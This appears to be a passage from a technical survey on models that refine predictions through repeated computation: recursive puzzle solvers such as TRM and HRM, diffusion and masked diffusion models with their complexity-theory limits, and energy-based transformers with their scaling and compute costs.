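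*Less is More* also introduced a simpler successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has one network of two layers. It keeps a current answer *y* and a working state *z*. In each round, it runs this sequence three times: it updates *z* six times using the puzzle, *y* and the old *z*, then updates *y* once. That makes 42 layers per round, or 672 in 16 rounds. The halting layer learns to predict whether the current answer is correct.

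Both models were trained on about 1,000 examples per task, plus many altered copies of those examples in most cases. Sudoku-Extreme consists of very hard 9 × 9 puzzles. In Maze-Hard, the model must find the shortest route through a 30 × 30 maze, where that route is more than 110 steps long. In ARC-AGI, the model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid within two attempts. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version.

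| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer that answers in one pass | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 to 19 million | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

Wang and colleagues also describe HRM as nearly perfect at Sudoku, but that result comes from training on 3.8 million puzzles instead of 1,000. The TRM score of 87.4% may be slightly high by chance. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 83.6% for TRM over three training runs, and *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 84.1%.

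Most of TRM's improvement on Sudoku depended on how it was trained. It scored 56.5% with HRM's shortcut and 87.4% with backpropagation through all seven updates in the last part of each round. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that the shortcut makes sense only near a fixed point, and that HRM is usually far from one when it uses the shortcut. Replacing the updates with a fixed-point solver slowed training and worsened the results. A network can therefore benefit from repeated improvement without reaching an equilibrium.

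### What drove the scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, analysed which parts of HRM mattered. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that training with many rounds instead of one raised accuracy from 19% to 39%. Replacing the two nested transformers with an ordinary one that made a single pass per round lowered accuracy only to 35.7%. Most of the gain thus came from improving the answer over several rounds rather than from the brain-inspired hierarchy.

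It's less clear how much of that gain comes from extra computation when the model answers. Wang and colleagues found that running more rounds at test time helped a lot on Sudoku but barely on ARC-AGI, where most solutions take only a few transformations. On ARC-AGI, the rounds may help mainly during training, by teaching the network to correct many different partial answers.

The steps within a round matter more on Sudoku. TRM scored 63.2% with 7 layers per round and 87.4% with 42, but 84.2% with 72. Using a four-layer network instead of a two-layer one, with about the same total depth, lowered its score to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit, memorising the few training examples instead of learning a general method.

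### Random paths and memory tokens

HRM and TRM always go through the same steps on a given puzzle, so an error can leave them stuck. Baek and colleagues' model, GRAM, adds random noise to each high-level update. Training adjusts the noise's average direction and size. GRAM solved 86.6% of the Sudoku puzzles with one attempt per puzzle, and 96.1% with a vote among 20 attempts. It also scored 50.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 9.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

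Baek and colleagues also ran TRM for 320 rounds instead of 16, which raised its Sudoku score from 83.6% to 92.1%. This took about as much arithmetic as 20 attempts by GRAM, but it took 2.8 seconds per puzzle compared with GRAM's 0.18, because GRAM's attempts can run at the same time. Starting TRM from 20 random states and taking a vote gave 91.2% without GRAM's training. So longer iteration helps on these puzzles, but several shorter attempts can be a better use of the same computation.

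Randomness matters more when a puzzle has several solutions. One such puzzle is placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. On 8 × 8 boards, TRM got 67% right and GRAM, with a single attempt at each, got 99.5%. On 10 × 10 boards, which had more solutions on average, TRM got 17.5% and GRAM got 90%. TRM is trained on different correct answers to the same input but can output only one, and a mixture of two solutions usually breaks the rules. Path independence is therefore less useful when there is no single right answer to converge on.

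A looped network also needs somewhere to keep intermediate results. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained a single transformer block with Adaptive Computation Time on 3.8 million Sudoku puzzles, with up to 18 loops. In some runs, the network had memory tokens in addition to the 81 cells. These are extra vectors that it reads and updates in every loop. The network solved 2.5% of test puzzles without memory tokens and about 57% with 8 to 32 of them. With 64, one of three runs failed.

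Memory could partly replace depth. When training penalised extra loops, the average number of loops fell from 11.6 with 8 memory tokens to 8.3 with 64, though Sapunov ran each setting only once. Total computation didn't fall, because each loop had more tokens to process.

The halting layer's initialization also made a large difference. When tokens initially had about a 50% chance of stopping at each loop, only 4 of 13 runs succeeded. In the others, the models learned to stop early and never learned to improve their answers by using more loops. When the initial chance was about 5%, all nine runs with 8 to 32 memory tokens succeeded.

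### From puzzles to general models

These experiments are good evidence that repeated computation helps on problems such as Sudoku. Even after training on 3.8 million puzzles, an eight-layer transformer that answered in one pass solved only 16.9%. Wang and colleagues found that making a transformer deeper improved its Sudoku score but making it wider didn't, which fits the theory of fixed depth.

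Iteration alone isn't enough for a network to solve new puzzles, however. When Sapunov trained the looped network on 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them, as was done for TRM, it learned those puzzles almost perfectly but solved only 6% to 8% of new ones. The two models differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show which part of TRM explains its better performance.

These results are also hard to extend to general models, because each network learns only one kind of puzzle. The version of TRM that does best on Sudoku solves no mazes. The researchers also build in knowledge of each task. For Sudoku, they turn each training puzzle into 1,000 more by shuffling it in ways that keep it valid. The network receives the full puzzle at the start, the answer has a known size, and the network can revise every cell in every round. A language model has to handle many kinds of question, often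 without a single correct answer to compare its output with after each round.

ARC-AGI is more varied, but HRM and TRM train on the example grids of the same tasks they are later tested on. They also learn a separate vector for each task and choose their answers by voting over about 1,000 altered versions of each one. They would need more training to attempt a new task in the same way, whereas a general language model can attempt it straight from the prompt.

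General models have also moved well ahead on this benchmark. In 2025, a system built around the language model Grok 4 scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra scored 55% on ARC-AGI-2 without written reasoning. These models are vastly larger, so the small networks remain impressive for their size. But if Jolicoeur-Martineau is right about overfitting, being small may help mostly when data is scarce, and developers of language models have far more data.

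Another obstacle is that the rounds have to run one after another in training as well as in use. Baek and colleagues call this a significant barrier to building much larger models of this kind.

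## Refining a candidate prediction: diffusion and energy-based models

A model can also start from a rough candidate for its prediction and improve it step by step, as the Tiny Recursive Model does with puzzle grids. Diffusion models and energy-based models apply this approach more generally. A diffusion model repeatedly removes noise from the candidate, while an energy-based model scores the candidate and changes it to improve the score. Both can take extra steps on a single prediction without writing out any reasoning.

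### How many denoising steps help

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real examples and train a network to remove it. The noisy version of an example *x*₀ is

*x* = √(1 − σ²) × *x*₀ + σ × noise,

where σ ranges from nearly 0 (almost clean) to 1 (pure noise). To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and runs the network again and again, lowering σ a little each time. With a 24-layer network and 50 steps, the computation passes through 1,200 layers, so diffusion looks like another way to add serial depth.

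In practice, extra steps soon stop helping. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu et al.) collects examples from earlier studies. Image quality stopped improving at about 300 steps. Depth estimates from photographs were about as good with 5 steps as with 100, and a language model's perplexity was similar with 32 steps and 1,024. Further training can often reduce the number of steps to between one and four with little loss of quality.

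*Perfect diffusion is TC^0* (Liu, 2025) describes a Sudoku experiment by Wewer and colleagues in which a diffusion model solved easy puzzles when it denoised all the digits at once, but failed on hard ones. It did better with fewer digits at a time, and best with one. Later digits could then build on finished ones, which may be what the extra steps lack when each one only removes a little noise everywhere.

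### The theorem on diffusion

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* offers a theoretical explanation. A single pass of a transformer can compute only problems in the class TC0. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, any problem that a diffusion model whose network has this limit solves with high probability is also in TC0, however many steps the model takes.

The bat-and-ball problem shows why. The only right answer is 5 cents, so *x*₀ = 5. At each step, the network estimates the score function, which gives the direction in which a noisy value becomes more probable. With a single right answer, this is

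score = (√(1 − σ²) × *x*₀ − *x*) / σ².

Suppose σ² is 0.99, so that the candidate is almost all noise, and its current value is 0.3. If the answer is 5, the score is (0.1 × 5 − 0.3)/0.99, or about 0.202. Working backwards from the score gives the answer, (0.3 + 0.99 × 0.202)/0.1 = 5. A network that computes the score exactly has therefore solved the problem in its first pass, and the remaining steps only remove noise from the candidate.

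The general proof uses a bound on the error after *T* steps, which Li and Yan published in 2024:

error ≤ *c* × (*d* (log *T*)³/*T* + ε √(log *T*)).

Here *c* is a constant, ε is the network's average error in estimating the score, and *d* is the intrinsic dimension of the set of solutions, roughly the number of independent ways a solution can vary. More steps shrink the first term but slowly increase the second. If *d* stays constant as the problem grows and ε is small enough, some fixed number of steps brings the error below one half for problems of every length. The total depth is then still fixed, because each step uses a fixed number of layers.

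The model's output is random, so the proof also has to turn the model into an ordinary circuit, which it does by running many copies with different noise and taking a majority vote. For example, if each copy is wrong 40% of the time, a vote among 12,000 copies has less than a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of being wrong on any given input. There are 10¹⁰⁰ inputs of 100 digits, so at least one choice of noise must give the right answer on all of them. The copies run in parallel and add no depth. The proof doesn't show how to find the right noise, so it places the problem in a version of TC0 that allows circuits no program can efficiently construct.

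The theorem doesn't apply if the network estimates the score badly. Liu's earlier paper constructs a deliberately bad diffusion model that can run any computer program. The candidate's position stores the program's counters, and the network supplies the forces that change them. Normal training wouldn't produce such a model, because it rewards accurate scores. The theorem therefore shows only that a model can't use denoising steps for this kind of serial computation while doing its training task well.

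The theorem also doesn't cover problems whose solutions can vary in more ways as they get longer. It applies to a question with a single short answer, but may not apply to one that the model answers with a long worked solution.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* lists repeated layers, but not diffusion, among the methods that can solve serial problems, even though both rerun the same network. The two differ in how training constrains their intermediate states. A looped transformer can store any useful partial result between loops, while a diffusion model's candidate is supposed to be a noisy version of the final answer at every step.

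*Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025), by contrast, argues that continuous diffusion models can, like looped transformers, solve problems in TC1, which allows circuits whose depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. The two results needn't conflict, because this one concerns what a model could compute with suitable weights, while the earlier one concerns what a model can compute if it estimates the score accurately.

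### Masked diffusion for text

Many diffusion models for text use masks instead of continuous noise. Every token starts out hidden, and the model fills in some of them at each step. In *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Svete and Sabharwal (2025) proved that such models can solve problems that a single pass cannot, because the filled-in tokens can hold intermediate results.

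Their idealised model has a planner that chooses which positions to fill or revise, and a predictor that chooses the tokens. If the model has room to write intermediate results, it can do the earlier calculation, (3 + 5) × (2 + 4) + (7 − 1) × (9 − 6), in three steps by filling in every result that is ready at each step.

A looped transformer also needs three loops for this, and Svete and Sabharwal proved that the two kinds of model are nearly equivalent. A masked diffusion model with *T* steps can solve the same problems as a transformer with *T* loops and blank tokens for working space, though it may need somewhat more space. For models with fixed-precision numbers and a polynomial amount of space, they found:

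| Denoising steps for an input of length *n* | What the model can solve |
| --- | --- |
| A constant number | Exactly the problems in AC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | Every regular language, including the A5 problem, and more |
| Proportional to (log *n*)ᵈ | Exactly the problems that AND, OR and NOT circuits of that depth can solve |
| Polynomial in *n* | Only problems in P |

A chain of thought with log *n* tokens is still limited to TC0, so masked diffusion needs far fewer steps than chain of thought on the A5 problem if TC0 ≠ NC1. Masked diffusion doesn't have this advantage on problems such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, which probably can't be solved much faster in parallel. Chain of thought takes less computation on these problems, because a masked diffusion model can't reuse stored keys and values in the usual way.

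The order in which the model fills in tokens matters. If it chooses positions at random and predicts every hidden token perfectly from whatever is visible, it can't solve any problem outside AC0. In the calculation above, it might have to fill in the final answer before any of the intermediate results, so a perfect predictor would need to do the whole calculation in one pass. The theorem on continuous diffusion rests on similar reasoning.

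Many real systems first fill in the tokens they are most confident about, which could let them start with the easy parts. But Svete and Sabharwal cite evidence that models using this rule tend to work through the text in order, which loses much of the parallelism. The proofs also assume a perfect planner, and transformers may have difficulty learning the arithmetic on token positions that it requires. The paper includes no experiments.

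*Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines the two methods. It repeats a block in the middle of the denoising network, so the vectors at masked positions can change several times before the model commits to any tokens.

Diffusion models can therefore spend more computation on a prediction, but they usually have no way to determine how much it needs. Gladstone and colleagues point out that these models follow a preset schedule of noise levels and don't score the current candidate. Energy-based models are meant to provide that score.

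### Predicting by lowering an energy

The energy-based transformer (EBT), which Gladstone and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, takes a context *x* and a candidate prediction *ŷ* as input and outputs a single number, the energy *E*(*x*, *ŷ*). A lower energy means that the two fit together better. The model starts with a random candidate and repeatedly applies the update

*ŷ* ← *ŷ* − α∇*E*(*x*, *ŷ*).

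The gradient ∇*E* points in the direction that raises the energy fastest, so the update moves the candidate the opposite way, and the step size α determines how far. The model's weights stay the same throughout. In the language version, the candidate is a probability for each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary, and each step shifts probability from some tokens to others.

The bat-and-ball problem can serve as an example again. If the ball costs *y* cents, the two items cost 2*y* + 100 cents together, and the total should be 110. A simple energy function is the square of the error in the total:

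*E* = (2*y* − 10)², with gradient ∇*E* = 8*y* − 40.

Starting from the intuitive answer of 10 cents, with α = 0.1, two updates give:

| | *y* | Total | *E* | ∇*E* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10 | 120 | 100 | 40 |
| After one step | 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 6 | 112 | 4 | 8 |
| After two steps | 6 − 0.1 × 8 = 5.2 | 110.4 | 0.16 | 1.6 |

Each step removes four-fifths of the remaining error. But if α were 0.25, the candidate would jump from 10 to 0 and back forever, and a larger α would send it further away each time. The step size also matters in real models, where Gladstone and colleagues found that poor choices often made training unstable.

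### Training through the steps

Here the energy function was written by hand, whereas an EBT has to learn one. A common method, contrastive training, lowers the energy of correct answers and raises the energy of wrong ones. This becomes impractical for predictions with many dimensions because there are too many wrong answers to cover.

Gladstone and colleagues instead train the model so that its own updates lead to the correct answer. The model starts from a random candidate and updates it a few times. Training then compares the final candidate with the correct answer, using the same loss as an ordinary model, and backpropagates through all the updates to adjust the weights.

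Each step already contains a gradient, so training has to calculate how that gradient changes when a weight changes, which requires second derivatives. Suppose that the energy in the example is *w*(2*y* − 10)², where *w* is a learned weight that starts at 1. The first step from 10 then leads to

*y*₁ = 10 − 0.1 × 40*w* = 10 − 4*w*.

*y*₁ is 6 when *w* = 1, and its derivative with respect to *w* is −4, so raising *w* by 0.25 makes the energy steep enough for one step to land exactly on 5. In a model with millions of weights, the full table of second derivatives would be enormous. Training requires only the product of this table with a vector, and the computation this takes grows in proportion to the size of the model.

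Language models train efficiently because they predict every token of a text at the same time. To keep this advantage, an EBT processes the real tokens and the candidates side by side. Each candidate can attend to the real tokens before it and to itself, but not to the correct answer or the other candidates. This roughly doubles the computation.

### Three ways to shape the energy

A model trained on short, direct routes to the answer may assign meaningless energies elsewhere, so extra steps or unusual starting points could lead to a wrong answer. Gladstone and colleagues use three techniques to prevent this. A replay buffer simulates longer runs of updates, which helps define the energy near its minimum. Random noise in each update moves candidates into regions away from the direct route. They also randomly vary the size and number of steps during training.

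A trained EBT can use extra computation in two ways. It can take more steps on one candidate, which Gladstone and colleagues call thinking longer. It can also refine several candidates from different random starting points and keep the one with the lowest energy, which they call self-verification. It can refine these candidates in parallel, so self-verification doesn't add serial steps.

To see which techniques mattered, they removed them one at a time and measured how much extra computation improved perplexity on a test of closing brackets correctly:

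| Version | Thinking longer | Thinking longer and self-verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All techniques | 7.2% | 18.7% |
| No random step size | −1.5% | 0.2% |
| No random number of steps | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| No added noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| No replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |

Randomising the step size was essential, and randomising the number of steps also helped a lot. The other two techniques added at most 1.7 points to the best result, and the gain from running more steps was about twice as large without them. The version without noise looks better if a developer wants the model to refine one prediction serially rather than choose among many candidates. These results come from one benchmark, so the smaller differences may not hold elsewhere.

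### How EBTs scale

Gladstone and colleagues compared EBTs with Transformer++, a standard modern transformer based on the design of Llama 2, and trained both from scratch on web text. They varied the amount of data, batch size, depth, width, number of parameters and training FLOPs, and measured how quickly each model improved. EBTs improved faster in every case, by up to 35%.

A model that improves at a higher rate isn't necessarily better yet. The largest advantages for text were in data and batch size, where the rate was more than 30% higher. The advantage was slight for parameters and FLOPs. The data and batch-size experiments used models with only 6 million parameters outside the embeddings. A later run with 49 million, on about 130 billion tokens, again showed a rate up to 35% higher for data.

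These comparisons of data give both models the same amount of text but not the same amount of computation. Training an ordinary transformer takes about 6*N* FLOPs per token for *N* parameters: 2*N* for the forward pass and 4*N* for the backward pass. An EBT needs a second backward pass at each step, and the side-by-side candidates double the total:

(2*N* + 4*N* + 4*N*) × 2 = 20*N* FLOPs per step.

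The scaling experiments used two steps, so training took 40*N* FLOPs per token, 6.7 times as many as Transformer++. A deeper or looped ordinary model that used that much computation might also learn more from the same text. The experiments don't include such a model, so they don't show how much of the advantage comes from learning an energy.

*Transformers Energized* gives a higher estimate of the overall compute EBTs need. It reports that they needed about ten times as many FLOPs as transformers to reach the same perplexity, in training runs of roughly 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. It also reports that EBTs' perplexity improved 3% faster than transformers' as FLOPs increased, so larger EBTs might eventually catch up.

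But a 3% advantage would take an extremely long time to make up a tenfold gap. Suppose that perplexity falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent 3% larger for EBTs. If the two models draw level when compute has grown by a factor of 10ᵘ, then

1.03 × (*u* − 1) = *u*,

which gives *u* ≈ 34. A third-party summary of the version that Gladstone and colleagues published at ICLR gives an advantage of about 9% for FLOPs, and the factor is then about 10¹², still out of reach. If the 35% rate for data also applied to compute, the factor would be around 7,000. Small errors in the measured rates would change these numbers enormously, so they aren't forecasts. They do show that the rates for compute, unlike those for data, give little reason to expect EBTs to overtake transformers.

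EBTs may be more attractive if high-quality text becomes scarcer than computing power. But the tests stopped at about 800 million parameters, and the largest experiment used around 1,300 hours on one A100 processor, so claims about models a thousand times larger are extrapolations.

### Gains from extra passes

The experiments on extra computation used a different version of the model, with the three techniques described above. It had about 44 million parameters and was trained on about 32 billion tokens. More passes improved its perplexity by up to 29% on four sets of text unlike its training data.

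In the preprint, Gladstone and colleagues describe this as 29% more improvement than Transformer++ achieved. In the abstract of the ICLR version, they write that inference-time performance improved by up to 29%. The second wording is clearer because Transformer++ cannot use more than one pass per token, so its improvement was necessarily zero. The experiment shows that an EBT benefits from extra passes, but not that it uses them better than a looped transformer would. It also doesn't include a comparison with written reasoning, the main alternative, because neither model was large enough to benefit from it.

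Extra computation helped most on the text that differed most from the training data. Gladstone and colleagues compare this to people relying on System 2 in unfamiliar situations. However, they found this trend in only five datasets, and they measured unfamiliarity by how much higher the perplexity was than on the training data. Text that is harder to predict for other reasons would also score as more unfamiliar.

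They also compared the two models' perplexity on several kinds of text:

| Text | Transformer++ | EBT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to the training data | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Elementary maths questions | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| Closing brackets | 131.5 | 125.3 |

The EBT's perplexity was worse on familiar text but better on three of the four other datasets, which suggests it generalises better. The largest difference, on school maths, is about 13%. But lower perplexity on maths problems doesn't mean a model can solve them, because most of the tokens are in the wording rather than the answer. Gladstone and colleagues chose perplexity because models this small get few answers right.

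In these experiments, the researchers set the number of steps the model took. Training used two or three steps, and training with more was too unstable. *Transformers Energized* also describes a fixed number of steps when the model is in use. So the 29% gain doesn't show that a model can determine on its own when a prediction needs more computation.

A model might be able to use the energy to decide when to stop, by halting once it no longer changes much. The energy fell faster for easy tokens such as "the" and "but" than for harder ones such as "problem", where it stayed high and didn't settle. With this rule, though, the model might spend the most steps on words that nobody could predict, as looped models tend to do with their halting rules.

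### Images and video

EBTs may be more useful for video and images, where a model can't easily write out its reasoning. Gladstone and colleagues trained models to predict the next frame of a video from earlier ones. The EBT was worse than Transformer++ at small sizes, but improved more than 33% faster as the models grew. Its energy fell when an object came into view and rose when the object left, so it seemed to reflect how predictable the scene was.

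Another experiment compared an EBT with a diffusion transformer at removing noise from photographs. The researchers trained both on one noise level and tested them on that level and on twice as much noise. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the average squared error of the pixels falls:

| | Diffusion transformer | EBT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PSNR at the training noise level | 26.6 | 27.3 |
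| PSNR at twice that level | 19.6 | 23.3 |
| Mean squared error at twice that level | 719 | 305 |
| Forward passes in the longest runs | 300 | 3 |

At the higher noise level, the EBT had less than half the error and used 99% fewer forward passes. Each of its steps also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Even with the backward passes included, the EBT used about 97% less computation.

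This is the most impressive result for EBTs, but the task suits them because their training directly minimised the squared error of the final image. Diffusion models are trained to produce one plausible image, which may have a larger squared error than a blurry average of several possibilities. An ordinary network trained to remove the noise in one pass would have been a useful comparison, since it might also have done well.

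The EBT did less well at creating images from captions, and the images were often blurred. Hundreds of photographs can match a caption about a giraffe with a long neck, and Gladstone and colleagues think training merges the low-energy regions around them into one, with its minimum near their average. The Tiny Recursive Model has a similar weakness on puzzles with several solutions.

They also tested whether the networks had learned useful features for recognising objects. A simple classifier trained on the EBT's internal vectors picked the correct category out of 1,000 in 5.3% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the diffusion transformer. Both results are poor, despite the large ratio between them.

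### Whether checking is easier than predicting

Gladstone and colleagues suspect that EBTs generalise well because checking a prediction is easier than making one. This is plausible for long answers that must satisfy clear rules. A program can check a completed Sudoku by looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, whereas finding the solution can take a long search.

Checking an answer has much less of an advantage over producing it when the answer is a single token. To check that the thousands digit of 4,817 × 6,392 is 0, a model needs the same column sum and carry that it would need to work out the digit.

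The same point follows from the theory of fixed depth. If an energy function with a fixed number of layers always gave the correct token in the A5 problem the lowest energy, a circuit could solve the problem by scoring every token in the vocabulary in parallel and picking the one with the lowest energy. This adds only constant depth, so the A5 problem would be in TC0. Therefore, if TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed-depth energy function can reliably check answers to the problem at every length.

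An EBT with inaccurate energies could still, in principle, gain from extra steps by doing useful computation on its way to an answer, like the "bad" diffusion model described earlier. But its energy would not reliably indicate whether the answer is right, and reliable checking is supposed to be the main advantage of having an energy.

More searching can also make predictions worse when the learned energy is wrong. Early in training, choosing the lowest-energy candidate out of ten sometimes gave worse predictions than choosing it out of two, because the model was more likely to find a wrong candidate with low energy. This problem shrank as training continued. On the bracket test, the gain from choosing among five candidates grew from 4–8% to 10–14%, but the other benchmarks didn't show this trend.

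Energy-based models might benefit more from scoring whole solutions than from scoring single tokens, since one check could then cover many connected choices. Earlier energy-based models did well on small reasoning problems. The language experiments with EBTs scored each next token separately, so they didn't test whether scoring whole solutions works better.

### Replications and a rival design

Independent evidence on EBTs is scarce. Rudraraju (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers*, a personal blog post, reports that no independent lab had published a replication ten months after the preprint appeared. Rudraraju may have missed one, but none of the results described here is a replication. The post also mentions that LeCun's company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 for a related approach, which shows investor interest but is not evidence that EBTs work at scale.

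The most informative comparison would be with a looped transformer. Gladstone and colleagues argue that looped and diffusion models implicitly learn the gradient of an energy, predicting the next change to the state directly without computing a score. This avoids a backward pass at every step, but these models then need another way to compare candidates or decide when to stop. An experiment with equal training compute could show whether the score is worth the extra computation.

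In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2026) made a small change to the standard GPT design so that its processing can be described as tokens moving across an energy landscape. They tested the modified model on Shakespeare's plays, nested operations on lists and ordinary web text, and report that it performs well and may be less prone to overfitting.

Dehmamy and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, these movements become gradient descent, which is how an EBT lowers its energy. Those conditions didn't necessarily produce the best models, so a network may benefit from an energy-based design without following the gradient exactly.
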